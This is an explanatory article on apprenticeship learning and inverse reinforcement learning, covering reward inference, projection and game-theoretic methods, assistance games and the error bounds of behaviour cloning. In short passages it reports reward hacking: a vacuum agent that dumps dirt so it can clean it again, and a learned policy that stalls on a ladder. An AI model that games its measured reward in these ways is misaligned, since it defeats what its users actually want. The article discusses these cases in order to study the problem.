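# Apprenticeship Learning from Human Intent: Inferring What a Person Wants Before Acting

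## What does it mean to learn what a person wants before acting?

Apprenticeship learning from human intent is an approach to AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. A system first works out what a person wants by watching them act and taking their feedback, then acts on their behalf. The AI system or robot is the *apprentice*, and the person is the *demonstrator*. What the demonstrator wants done is the *intent*, or *goal*, written as θ. At the start, only the demonstrator knows the goal.

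Highway driving is the standard example, and a good one, because millions of people drive competently but hardly any could say exactly what they are doing. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) lists some of the things a driver constantly trades off: a safe following distance, the kerb, pedestrians, a reasonable speed, perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane, and not too many lane changes. An engineer who wants a machine to drive like that can copy the driver, write down what good driving is, or infer what the driver is trying to achieve and have the machine pursue it.

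### Copy, specify or infer

Copying, usually called *behaviour cloning*, means recording what the driver did in each situation and training a model to predict it. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, describe it as ordinary supervised learning, with situations as inputs, the demonstrator's actions as outputs and no account of why the demonstrator chose them. If the car drifts slightly into a position the driver was never in, the model has no example to follow, so its next mistake is likely to be bigger. This problem is known as *covariate shift*. Retracing the driver's path, a more literal kind of copying, fails at once because the traffic is different every time.

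The second option is to specify the goal in advance as a *reward function*, a rule that assigns each state or action a number for how good it is. This is easy for chess. The whole function in Van Roy's *Reward Learning* (2025) is 1 for a won position, −1 for a lost one and 0 for everything else. For driving, somebody has to choose a weight for every consideration on the list above, and so decide, for example, how many metres of following distance one lane change is worth. Abbeel and Ng did not believe they could confidently write such a function. In their experience, engineers adjust the numbers by hand until the behaviour looks right. They add that the true reward may be easy to state in English, perhaps as the driver's personal happiness. But a program needs that happiness as a function of lanes and distances.

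Inferring treats the driving as evidence. The apprentice estimates which reward function would explain what the driver did, then looks for its own way of scoring well on it. The first step is *inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL). In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system receives a reward function and searches for behaviour that earns a high reward. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) describes IRL algorithms as inferring a reward function that explains an expert's demonstrations. The apprentice infers the goal first because a goal should transfer to new situations better than a list of moves. Abbeel and Ng call the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", but they present this as a founding presupposition of reinforcement learning, so it is a premise of the approach and not a finding.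 The premise is intuitive, though, because a model of where one driver steered on Tuesday is of little use in Wednesday's traffic jam, whereas an estimate of how much that driver minds a collision, compared with a lane change, still applies.

The literature uses "imitation learning" inconsistently. Abbeel and Ng give it as another name for apprenticeship learning, and Gammelli and colleagues also classify IRL as imitation. The narrower sense, copying behaviour, keeps imitation distinct from inferring what a person wants.

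### The vocabulary, on a simulated road

Abbeel and Ng also built a small driving simulator, which helps illustrate the technical terms. The car travels at 25 metres per second, faster than everything else on the road. Its situation at any instant is the *state*, and the features that matter are which lane or verge it is on and how far it is from the nearest car in that lane. It has five *actions*: steer to one of three lanes, or drive off the road along the left or right side. *Transition probabilities* are the chances of reaching each possible next state from the present state after a given action. States, actions, transition probabilities and a reward together make a *Markov decision process* (MDP), the standard model of step-by-step choice. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on earlier ones.

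In this simulator the reward of a state s is a weighted sum of its features,

R(s) = w · φ(s),

where φ(s) lists the features and w holds one weight for each. A *policy* is a rule that says which action to take in each state, or with what probability to take it. The value of a policy is the total reward it collects on average, E[Σ γᵗR(sₜ)], where the discount factor γ, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, makes later rewards count for less.

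A *demonstration* is a record of the demonstrator doing the task. For each of five driving styles, one of the two researchers drove the simulator for two minutes, which at ten samples a second gives 1,200 states. In the style they named "nice", the driver avoided collisions above all and then preferred the right lane. From that record, their algorithm computed weights of about −0.077 on collisions, 0.032 on the right lane and 0.008 on the middle lane. In the "nasty" style, the driver hit as many cars as possible, and the weight on collisions was +0.234. The signs of these weights match the driving styles, although the theory behind the algorithm only guarantees how well the resulting policy performs, not what the individual weights will be. Nothing in the method screens out bad goals, so an apprentice that is good at inferring intent will also learn harmful intent from a demonstration like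 the nasty one.

*Feedback* is evidence from a person judging behaviour instead of producing it. In the common form that Van Roy describes, the person compares two short stretches of behaviour, such as two ways of overtaking a lorry, and picks the better one. The learning algorithm assumes that people are more likely to pick the stretch with more reward, and adjusts its estimate of the reward to fit their choices.

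Neither kind of evidence settles the goal at once, so the apprentice keeps a *belief*, a probability for each goal the person might have. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026), the robot revises this belief by Bayes' rule after every human action. Suppose that after overtaking, drivers who prefer the right lane move back to the right nine times in ten, and drivers who prefer the middle lane do so three times in ten. An apprentice that started at even odds and sees a driver move back should put 75% on the right-lane goal, and 90% after seeing the same thing again. Most of the difficulty is in getting those assumed frequencies right. If real drivers move back for some other reason, such as a traffic law, the apprentice will reach the wrong conclusion even though its arithmetic is correct.

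*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines *regret* as the reward the robot would collect if it knew the true goal, minus the reward it collects by acting on the inferred one. If the "nice" weights above were the true ones, an apprentice that sat in the middle lane of an empty road would lose about 0.024 in reward at every time step. If roadworks closed every lane but the right one, the same mistaken apprentice would lose nothing, because both goals would then lead to the same action.

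An apprentice can do well while quite unsure of the goal. This matters because some doubt always remains. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell found in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* that a large set of reward functions is consistent with the same optimal behaviour. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, including the demonstrator's.

### Learning, then deployment

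Hadfield-Menell and colleagues divide apprenticeship into a *learning phase*, in which the person and the robot take turns acting and the robot gathers evidence about θ, and a *deployment phase*, in which the robot acts alone. In the learning phase of their experiment, a simulated person steers a robot around a grid for the first half of the time steps while the robot observes. In the deployment phase, the robot starts again from a random square with nobody steering.

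"Before acting" means something slightly different in each phase. During learning, the apprentice can act, but it does not yet commit to one reading of what the person wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a person teaching a robot to make coffee. The person shows it where the spare supplies are, the robot asks what the button with the puffy steam symbol is for, and it tries the machine under guidance, even if the first cups are undrinkable. These actions are low-stakes, supervised, and taken largely to gather evidence. The robot commits to a reading in deployment. In the two-phase model, it learns nothing more about the goal once it is on its own, so any error left in its belief stays there.

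Cleanly separating learning from acting is a simplification that suits many uses poorly. A household assistant, for example, keeps meeting new situations. Van Roy argues that when the environment and the person's preferences are complex, nobody can collect enough data in advance to keep the learned reward function from being severely wrong somewhere. He gives the example of King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold. The story could have ended well if the genie had been unsure what Midas wanted and had asked whether he meant food too.

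Lazarski and Fernández Fisac do not separate learning and acting into phases. In their model, the human moves first at every time step, and the robot observes the move and updates its belief before choosing its own. They add that a robot would typically lose confidence and do nothing if it saw a human action that fit none of the goals it was considering. The robot still learns before it acts, but it gets some evidence before each decision instead of all of it before the first, and there is no point at which learning ends.

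### Serving a goal without adopting it

A robot that learns a person's reward function should not simply adopt it as its own. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with coffee. A robot running inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) can infer from people's behaviour, especially in the morning, that they want coffee. If the robot then wanted coffee for itself, it would be useless at best, and at worst it would compete with its owner for coffee.

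Their solution is to permanently define the robot's objective as the *person's* reward, whatever that turns out to be. As the robot learns, it updates its estimate of what serves the person but continues to serve that same person. If it learns that its owner wants coffee, it should make sure the owner gets some.

This distinction did not matter in the driving work because the apprentice takes over the demonstrator's own seat, and "the car is in the right lane" describes the same state whoever is driving. The two readings differ once the person and the machine are present together with different bodies and different jobs, as is normal for an assistant.

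### Why not simply state the goal?

The safety motive is older than any of these methods. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, considered machines that act so quickly and irrevocably that people lack the information to intervene before the action is complete. He warned that anyone who starts such a machine needs to be certain beforehand that its goal is "the purpose which we really desire" and not a showy imitation of it. In one of his examples, a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity bankrupts its owner with unsellable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier. In another, the sorcerer's apprentice sets a broom to carrying water and nearly drowns. If correction may come too late, the purpose has to be right, or at least open to revision, before the machine starts.

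Stating the purpose more carefully helps less than one might think. Russell and Norvig (1995), in *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their AI textbook, consider a vacuum-cleaning agent scored on the amount of dirt it cleans up in an eight-hour shift. A clever agent will score very well on this seemingly sensible measure by bringing in a load of dirt each morning and cleaning it up quickly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues cite a later version in which the robot repeatedly dumps and re-cleans the same dirt. The owner wanted a clean floor, but, as Russell and Norvig point out, weighing dirt is easier than judging how clean a floor is, and the easier measurement became the goal.

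Demonstrations contain information that the stated reward left out. Someone who valued cleaning up dirt for its own sake would empty the vacuum bag onto the carpet and start again, but a person cleaning a room doesn't do this. An apprentice trying to infer whether the person wants to collect dirt or have a clean floor can count that omission as evidence for the clean floor, and the designer doesn't have to foresee that an agent might dump dirt to collect it again.

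Van Roy reports that learned rewards often do better than hand-written ones but remain open to the same kind of exploitation. He cites an experiment with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the player climbs a ladder on the way to a key. People judging short clips tend to favour progress towards the key. The learning algorithm treated that progress as valuable in itself, rather than as a means of reaching the key, and the resulting policy stalled at the top of the ladder.

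### Where the idea came from

Russell's *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)* (1998) posed the inverse problem of inferring a reward function from behaviour. Two years later, he and Ng formalised it for MDPs, gave three algorithms, and named apprenticeship learning as one possible use. In 2004, Abbeel and Ng focused on that use, with a method that can perform nearly as well as the demonstrator without recovering the demonstrator's true reward. In all of this work, the demonstrator does the task while the learner watches. In 2016, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead modelled the person and the robot as players in a cooperative game with a shared reward, where the person may choose to teach. Researchers now call such models *assistance games*. Alan Fern and colleagues had already studied assistants facing a hidden goal, but they modelled the human as part of the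 environment. The idea also spread beyond robots around this time, with *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) observing that real-world tasks such as running a business come with no reward function, and that the objective is available only indirectly, through the user's intentions. Early assistance games had about ten possible goals or fewer. *AssistanceZero* (2025) moved to an environment with roughly 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, though in 2026 Lazarski and Fernández Fisac still described exact solutions as intractable in general.

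## How can an apprentice match an expert without being told the reward?

Many reward functions explain the same behaviour, so an apprentice that had to find the true one before acting might never act. Abbeel and Ng's apprentice instead looks for a policy that would get about as much reward as the demonstrator's under every reward function in a large family. If the true reward function is in that family, the apprentice does not need to identify it.

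### Why matching a few totals is enough

The family consists of weighted sums of features, R(s) = w · φ(s), as in the driving simulator. Each feature lies between 0 and 1, and the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1. The apprentice is given the features, the way the environment responds to its actions, and recordings of the demonstrator, whom this literature calls the expert, but it is not given w. The demonstrator needs only to try to maximise the reward, "without necessarily succeeding".

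In the value of a policy π, the same weights apply at every time step, so they come out of the sum:

E[Σ γᵗ w · φ(sₜ)] = w · E[Σ γᵗ φ(sₜ)] = w · μ(π).

The vector μ(π) holds the policy's *feature expectations*, the average discounted total of each feature under that policy. With a discount factor of 0.9, a feature that is always present adds up to 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. A car that starts in the middle lane, moves right at the next time step and stays there scores 9 for the right lane and 1 for the middle lane. A linear reward depends only on these totals, so how smoothly the car changed lanes doesn't matter unless smoothness is one of the features.

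Write μ_E for the demonstrator's feature expectations, and suppose the apprentice finds a policy whose own totals lie within a straight-line distance ε of them. Then, for any weights in the family,

|w · μ(π) − w · μ_E| ≤ ‖w‖₂ ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖₂ ≤ 1 · ε = ε.

The left-hand side is the difference in reward between apprentice and demonstrator. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, it is at most the length of w times the distance between the two sets of totals. The length of w is at most 1 because the absolute values of its entries add up to at most 1. So the apprentice's reward is at most ε below the demonstrator's for any such w.

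### Inventing rewards to find the policy

An apprentice can't set its feature totals directly. It can only choose a policy, and there are far too many to try. On a grid of 128 by 128 squares with four possible moves, there are about 10⁹⁸⁶⁴ policies that pick one fixed move per square. But ordinary reinforcement learning can find the best policy for any *given* reward, so Abbeel and Ng's algorithm keeps making up rewards and solving for them:

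1. Pick any policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights, of length at most 1, under which the demonstrator outperforms every policy found so far by the widest margin t.
3. If t is no more than ε, stop.
4. Otherwise, find the best policy for those weights, add it to the collection and return to step 2.

Step 2, the inverse reinforcement learning step, produces a guess at what the demonstrator might want, given that none of the apprentice's policies so far does as well. It solves the same mathematical problem as a support vector machine, a standard classifier that separates two groups of points with the widest possible gap. One group is the demonstrator's single point, and the other is all the apprentice's policies. The *max-margin* version of the algorithm is named after this gap.

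When the loop stops, for any choice of reward weights, at least one policy in the collection scores no more than ε below the demonstrator. This holds for the true reward too, but the apprentice still doesn't know that reward, so it can't tell which policy is good enough. A person can look through the policies and choose one. Abbeel and Ng did this in the driving experiment after 30 rounds, so those results depend partly on human judgment of good driving.

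Alternatively, the apprentice can mix its policies. It computes the blend whose average totals come closest to the demonstrator's, then at the start of each run draws one policy at random, with the blend's probabilities, and follows it to the end. Because it draws only once per run, the blend's average totals are exactly the weighted average of its policies' totals. Drawing again at every time step would take the car into situations that no single policy would have reached, and the blend's totals would no longer match that weighted average.

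### A round of the projection method by hand

Abbeel and Ng's simpler version, the *projection method*, needs no optimisation software for step 2. It tracks only the feature totals of the current mixture and subtracts them from the demonstrator's totals to get the weights for the next reward.

Suppose the two features are time in the right lane and time in the middle lane, with a discount factor of 0.9. The car starts in the middle lane. The demonstrator's discounted totals are (6, 3), which leaves 1 out of 10 for the left lane. The apprentice's first policy, chosen arbitrarily, mostly stays in the middle lane, with totals of (2, 8).

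The first reward is the gap (6, 3) − (2, 8) = (4, −5), which favours the right lane and penalises the middle one. The best policy for it moves right immediately and stays there, with totals of (9, 1). That overshoots. The closest mixture of the two policies lies where a perpendicular from the demonstrator's point meets the line between them, and the share of the second policy is

(7, −7) · (4, −5) / (7² + 7²) = 63/98 ≈ 0.64.

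Mixing about 64% of the second policy with 36% of the first gives (6.5, 3.5). This reduces the distance to the demonstrator from 6.40 to 0.71, so the mixture scores at most 0.71 below the demonstrator under any admissible reward.

The next round would try the reward (6, 3) − (6.5, 3.5) = (−0.5, −0.5), which penalizes the right and middle lanes equally. This reward doesn't describe the demonstrator's driving, since the demonstrator spends nine-tenths of the discounted time in those two lanes, but it sends the apprentice to the left lane, which the mixture so far never uses. The best policy for this reward moves left at once and has totals of (0, 1). Blending in about 9% of that policy brings the mixture to roughly (5.90, 3.27), at a distance of 0.29 from the demonstrator's totals.

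The max-margin version would do better at this point because it can reweight all three policies, and weights of 29%, 60% and 11% give (6, 3) exactly. The projection method can only move along the line from its current mixture to the newest policy. In practice the difference seems small. On the 128-by-128 grid, Abbeel and Ng found that both versions converged at similar speeds, with the projection method slightly faster.

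On most trips the finished mixture keeps to the right lane, on about a third it drives mainly in the middle, and occasionally it spends the whole trip on the left. No single trip resembles the demonstrator's. *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe* (Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues, 2019) restates a formula that turns such a mixture into one policy with the same feature totals. The new policy randomises in each state, weighting each policy in the mixture by how often it takes each action there. Both the mixture and the single policy match the demonstrator only on average, which is enough if the reward is linear in the features but might not satisfy a passenger.

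### How many rounds, and how many demonstrations

Abbeel and Ng prove two theorems, which apply to both versions. The first bounds the number of rounds. With k features, the loop stops after at most

n = O( k / ((1 − γ)²ε²) · log( k / ((1 − γ)ε) ) )

rounds, where O means "up to a constant factor". The proof shows that, as long as the distance to the demonstrator exceeds ε, each round shrinks it by at least a fixed proportion.

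For 10 features, a discount factor of 0.9 and ε = 0.1, that proportion is about five parts in a million. The formula in the proof then gives an upper limit of about 1.15 million rounds, while the driving experiment used 30.

Zahavy and colleagues explain the method's behaviour by showing that, with a slight modification, it is the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, a 1956 technique for minimising a function over a region too complicated to describe explicitly. Known results about Frank–Wolfe remove the logarithm from the bound. They also suggest letting the apprentice take "away steps", which reduce the weight of poor policies it picked up early on. The number of rounds then grows only with log(1/ε), although the speed also depends on the geometry of the MDP. In a 5-by-5 grid and a driving simulator, the version with away steps approached the demonstrator clearly faster.

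The second theorem is about people's time. So far μ_E has been an exact vector, but the apprentice has to estimate it by averaging over m recorded demonstrations. To finish within ε of the demonstrator's performance with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to have

m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² · log(2k/δ).

With the same numbers and 95% confidence, this is 20/0.0001 × log 400, or about 1.2 million demonstrations. Each could be short, since at that discount everything after the first 44 steps adds less than 0.1 to any total, but recording a million of them would still be impractical.

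The required number of demonstrations is so large because an allowed loss (ε) of 0.1 is strict when totals can reach 10, and because the proof requires all ten estimates to be accurate to within 0.016 at once. Allowing a loss of 1 instead reduces the number to about 12,000. In the driving experiment, one two-minute recording per style was enough for the apprentice to reproduce each style recognisably. The theorem is a worst-case guarantee, so it shows that the required number grows only moderately with the number of features, but not how many demonstrations to collect in practice.

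The formula does contain 1/ε², though, so halving the permitted loss quadruples the number of demonstrations needed. *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations* (Chakraborty and Ma, 2026) proves that this cannot be avoided in general when demonstrators are imperfect. The proof concerns a one-step version of the problem, in which the apprentice sees a prompt and returns an answer. Suppose there are two possible answers, only one of them good, and the demonstrator gives the good one 52% of the time. To get within one percentage point of that, the apprentice has to work out which answer the demonstrator slightly favours, and detecting such a small preference takes on the order of 10,000 examples. If the demonstrator always gave the good answer, one example would reveal it, and more generally the number of examples needed with optimal demonstrators grows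 as 1/ε. An apprentice that may return two answers and is scored on the better one also avoids the 1/ε² requirement, because it can return both.

*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) improves the rate in a different way, for methods in the maximum-entropy family with linear rewards. Earlier guarantees for such methods had an error that shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of demonstrations. The new guarantee improves this to 1/n once n is large enough. The paper measures error as a divergence between the apprentice's and the demonstrator's whole trajectories. This divergence behaves like a squared distance, so the improvement may be smaller when measured in lost reward.

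### A good match with the wrong reward

All these guarantees cover the apprentice's performance, not whether it finds the true reward. In the lane example, the apprentice matches the demonstrator perfectly without learning what the driver wants. The demonstrator's point (6, 3) lies inside the triangle formed by the apprentice's three policies, so for any weights on the two lanes, at least one of those policies does at least as well as the demonstrator. The only reward built from these features that makes the demonstrator's driving optimal is therefore zero everywhere, which is what the max-margin search returns.

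Gammelli and colleagues note that this can happen whenever the demonstrator is suboptimal. They describe a variant, maximum margin planning, that allows some margin violations at a penalty and so still produces an informative reward. The projection method has a similar problem. Its weights are defined as the remaining gap between the mixture and the demonstrator, so as the match improves, they reflect only small leftover errors.

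None of this matters if the apprentice will do the same job in the same environment, with the same features and the same range of starting situations. For example, an apprentice that drives a car on the demonstrator's stretch of motorway, in similar traffic, can match the demonstrator's feature totals without knowing which features the demonstrator cares about. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour make the same distinction. For imitation in one environment, they focus on the behaviour that the recovered reward produces, and the reward itself becomes interesting when someone wants to transfer it to a new environment.

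Suppose the right lane is the only smooth one, and "right lane" and "smooth surface" are separate features. A driver who demonstrates by moving right at once scores 9 on both. The driver may care about the lane, the surface or some combination, and an apprentice that also stays right loses nothing in any of these cases. Then a road crew resurfaces the left lane while the right one wears out. If the driver cared about the surface, the apprentice's old policy now scores almost 0 on what the driver wants, out of a possible 9 or so.

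Solving again with the recovered reward doesn't help. The two features had identical totals under every policy on the old road, so the projection method gave them identical weights. With those weights, both lanes on the new road get the same score. The apprentice could not have learned the difference from those demonstrations, however many it saw.

A similar problem arises when the apprentice's body differs from the expert's. Gammelli and colleagues point out that a policy that is optimal for the expert may not be optimal for a machine with different dynamics or capabilities. A lorry that learns from the driver of a sports car may be unable to reach the car's feature totals. The inequality still holds, but its ε becomes the distance from the car's totals to the nearest totals the lorry can reach. That distance may be large, and the nearest totals may not be the best ones under the true reward.

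The guarantee also depends on the list of features. Abbeel and Ng show that if the true reward includes something the list omits, the additional loss is at most proportional to the size of the omission. Suppose the list omits passenger comfort, which raises or lowers the true reward by up to 0.05 per time step. At a discount factor of 0.9, comfort can change the value of each policy by up to 0.5 in either direction, so an apprentice with perfectly matched features could still do worse than the demonstrator by as much as 1.0. Giving every combination of state and action its own feature removes the problem in principle, since any reward is then a weighted sum of features. But the 128-by-128 grid would then need 65,536 features and, at the accuracy used above, a worst-case requirement of about 19 billion demonstrations.

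### Doing better than the demonstrator

Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (2007), observe that an apprentice that matches the demonstrator's feature totals will do almost as well as the demonstrator, but also "almost as badly". For example, an apprentice that matches a poor driver will also drive poorly.

The remedy also requires knowing whether each feature is good or bad. The designer defines every feature so that more of it is better, for example "not in contact with another car" instead of "collision". The weights are then nonnegative and add up to 1, but nobody needs to know how large each one is.

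Syed and Schapire then treat the problem as a game between two players with opposite interests. The apprentice chooses a mixture of policies ψ, and an imaginary opponent chooses the weights that make the apprentice look worst in comparison with the demonstrator. The apprentice's best guaranteed result is

v* = max over ψ, min over w, of [w · μ(ψ) − w · μ_E].

The game's value, v*, is never negative. If the opponent had to choose the weights first, the apprentice could respond with the best policy for those weights, which is at least as good as the demonstrator's. The order of play doesn't change the value of such games, by John von Neumann's minimax theorem, so some mixture of policies does at least as well as the demonstrator under every possible weighting. If some mixture exceeds the demonstrator on *every* feature, v* is positive and the apprentice does strictly better whatever the true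 weights are.

To find the mixture, the algorithm starts with equal weights on all features and solves for the best policy. It then lowers each feature's weight according to how well that policy did on it relative to the demonstrator, so the features where the apprentice lags count for more in the next round. After the final round, it mixes all the policies equally. The number of rounds grows with log k, compared with k log k for the projection method.

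The bound on demonstrations also grows more slowly with the number of features. For the earlier example with 10 features, it is about 1.1 million, hardly better than Abbeel and Ng's bound, but with 100 features it is 1.5 million, compared with 16.6 million from their formula. Syed and Schapire believed that this part of their analysis also applied to the projection method, and *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) presents their tighter bound as valid for both methods.

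The two methods were tested in a driving simulator with features for speed, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. One demonstrator drove fast and was indifferent to collisions, while another drove slowly and tried to hit cars and leave the road.

| Driver | Speed | Collisions per second | Off-road events per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast demonstrator | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Projection method, after the fast demonstrator | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
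| Game method, after the fast demonstrator | Fast | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bad demonstrator | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Projection method, after the bad demonstrator | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Game method, after the bad demonstrator | Medium | 0 | 0 |
| Game method, no demonstrator | Medium | 0 | 0 |

The projection method reproduced both drivers' faults exactly, and the game method improved on both drivers. The last row shows a version with no demonstrator, in which the apprentice maximises its worst-case reward. It drove as fast as it could without risking a collision. Watching the fast driver therefore made the apprentice more dangerous than watching nobody, with 0.5 collisions per second instead of none. This follows from the guarantee, because as far as the apprentice knows, the true reward could depend almost entirely on speed, in which case it can only be sure of matching a fast demonstrator by driving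 fast itself.

The apprentice improves on the bad driver, who was trying to hit cars, because the designer's features already defined collisions as bad. This is often good for safety, since Abbeel and Ng's method would have learned the driver's goal and pursued it. But the apprentice is no longer inferring what the demonstrator wants, and if the designer gets a feature's sign wrong, it will override a good demonstrator, such as an ambulance driver who uses the verge to get past a jam. Syed and Schapire recommend including both a feature and its negative wherever the sign is in doubt. If the designer does this for every feature, v* falls to zero and the method goes back to mimicking the demonstrator.

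### Adding a guess about the reward

A designer often knows more than signs. A shopkeeper's accountant, for instance, has a fair idea of what stock costs to buy and store. Junca and Leiva (2025), in *Apprenticeship learning with prior beliefs using inverse optimization*, let the designer supply a complete guess and then balance it against the demonstrations. They work with costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed, and choose the cost function c that minimises

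α‖c − ĉ‖² + (demonstrator's expected cost under c − lowest possible expected cost under c).

Here ĉ is the designer's guess at the true cost function. The first term grows as c moves away from ĉ, and the bracket measures how far from optimal the demonstrator would be if c were the true cost function. The number α sets how much the guess counts. At α = 0 the problem reduces to standard apprenticeship learning, in which any cost function that explains the demonstrator's behavior is acceptable. The apprentice then follows the best policy for the chosen c. Bayesian methods also use prior knowledge, but they keep a probability for every candidate goal instead of choosing a single cost function.

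Their clearest example is a shop with room for 15 units and average demand of 10 per period. A unit costs 3 to order and 0.5 to hold, and sells for 15. The best policy is always to restock to 14. The demonstrator behaves as though ordering cost 5 and holding cost 8, and so keeps too little stock. The designer's guess is 4 for ordering, 2 for holding and 14 for the price, which is also wrong but closer. With α = 0.1, the apprentice's policy matched the best one except at the five highest stock levels, where it ordered one or two units.

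It recovered costs of about 3.4, 2.3 and 14.1. The holding cost is further from the truth than the designer's guess was, because the demonstrator's behaviour raised the estimate. So this apprentice, too, performs well without finding the true reward, and its figures would be risky to reuse in a shop with slower sales, where holding costs matter more.

Junca and Leiva also varied α with the same poor demonstrator, and the apprentice beat the demonstrator at every value they tried. That test was easy, though, because the designer's guess was the true cost function. When they used an optimal demonstrator and increased the error in the guess, up to 100%, the recovered costs moved further from the true costs. In a grid world where the guess included only half of the obstacles and goals, a moderate α recovered the costs more accurately, while a large α tended to miss obstacles that were absent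 from the guess and rarely appeared in the demonstrations.

The designer has to base the guess on something other than the demonstrations, such as market prices or physical limits. A guess derived from the demonstrator's behaviour will agree with that behaviour and can't correct it. Junca and Leiva leave open how to choose α. The designer can't choose it from the demonstrations alone, because α represents how much to trust them.

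## When does inferring a goal beat copying the person or writing the reward by hand?

An apprentice that infers a goal needs features, a way to plan, and either a model of its surroundings or somewhere to practise, while a copier needs only recordings and an ordinary prediction model. Copying also works well in robotics. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that copied human demonstrations solved tasks that competing reinforcement-learning methods could not, and that demonstrations capture things that are hard to specify, such as how firmly to grasp a wet cup. The oldest justification for inferring the goal anyway is that a copier's mistakes accumulate.

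### How small errors grow

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the loss from covariate shift, a copier's drift into states the demonstrator never visited, can grow with the square of the task's length. Suppose a copier chooses wrongly in a fraction ε of the states along the demonstrator's route, the task has T steps, and a step can cost at most 1. If J is the expected total cost, then

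J(copier) ≤ J(demonstrator) + T²ε.

A two-minute drive in Abbeel and Ng's simulator is 1,200 steps. A copier that errs once in 10,000 steps would average only 0.12 errors per drive if it stayed on the demonstrator's route, but the bound allows an average loss of 144 steps. In the worst case, all the errors fall on the first step, where the copier goes wrong in 12% of drives and never recovers. It loses all 1,200 steps in those drives, for an average loss of 12% of 1,200, or 144. With one error in 1,000 steps, the bound rises to 1,440, which gives no guarantee because a drive can lose at most 1,200 steps.

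One remedy is to let the copier make its mistakes during training. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) does this with a method called DAgger. The copier drives, the demonstrator states what they would have done in each situation it got into, and the copier retrains on everything collected so far. If ε now measures errors in the states the copier itself reaches, the copier loses at most uTε more reward than the demonstrator, where u is the most reward that one wrong action can lose if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. If a bad turn of the wheel loses ten steps' worth of reward, the limit is 10 × 0.12 = 1.2 instead of 144. If it sends the car over a cliff, u is as large as the reward for the rest of the drive, and the guarantee is no better than before. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of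 Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that, in the worst case, querying the demonstrator cannot improve on copying.

An apprentice with an inferred reward has another way to recover. In a state the demonstrator never visited, it can still work out which actions lead to high reward if it knows how its surroundings respond or can try things out. Without either, recordings alone may not show which correction is right. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove that when actions vary smoothly, as steering angles do, a copier's error can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in a system where disturbances die out on their own. In their construction, the recordings fit two possible systems, and the right correction for one destabilises the other. Doing nothing would be safe in both, but it wouldn't imitate the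 demonstrator.

The result also applies to IRL when the apprentice has only the recordings, so a good part of the protection comes from access to the environment rather than from the reward itself. Copiers can also avoid the result by committing to several actions at a time, or by learning from demonstrations that cover a wide enough range of situations. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies both remedies.

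### When copying is good enough

For discrete actions, such as choosing a lane or the next word, newer theory is much kinder to copying. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, analyse copiers trained with the logarithmic loss, the standard loss for language models, which penalises a copier for giving low probability to what the demonstrator actually did. Suppose the demonstrator always acts the same way in the same state, and the demonstrator's policy is one of N policies that the copier could learn. With n demonstrations, the copier's expected loss is then at most

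8R · log(2N/δ) / n

with probability 1 − δ, where R is the largest total reward the task can give. The length of the task doesn't appear. For a pass-or-fail task (R = 1) with a million candidate policies and 95% confidence, about 1,400 demonstrations bring the loss down to 0.1, whether the task takes ten steps or ten thousand.

The errors don't compound here because the copier and the demonstrator follow the same path until their first disagreement. The copier is therefore as likely to depart from the demonstrator at some point on its own drives as on the demonstrator's drives, which it trained on. Foster and colleagues also tested this on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, and the copier's loss did not grow with the length of the task.

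The guarantee has conditions, though. If each step can earn a separate reward, R and the loss both grow with the length of the task. If the copier learns a separate rule for every time step, N grows too and the bound becomes quadratic again. The copier also needs more demonstrations when the demonstrator's actions vary at random.

The copier must also be able to represent what the demonstrator does, and it often can't when the person sees things that the robot's sensors miss. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi and Block, 2025) proves that, without this condition, any training objective in the style of next-word prediction must amplify errors at least in proportion to length. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) varied the length of a task from 50 to 450 steps and found that the performance of this kind of copier depended strongly on length.

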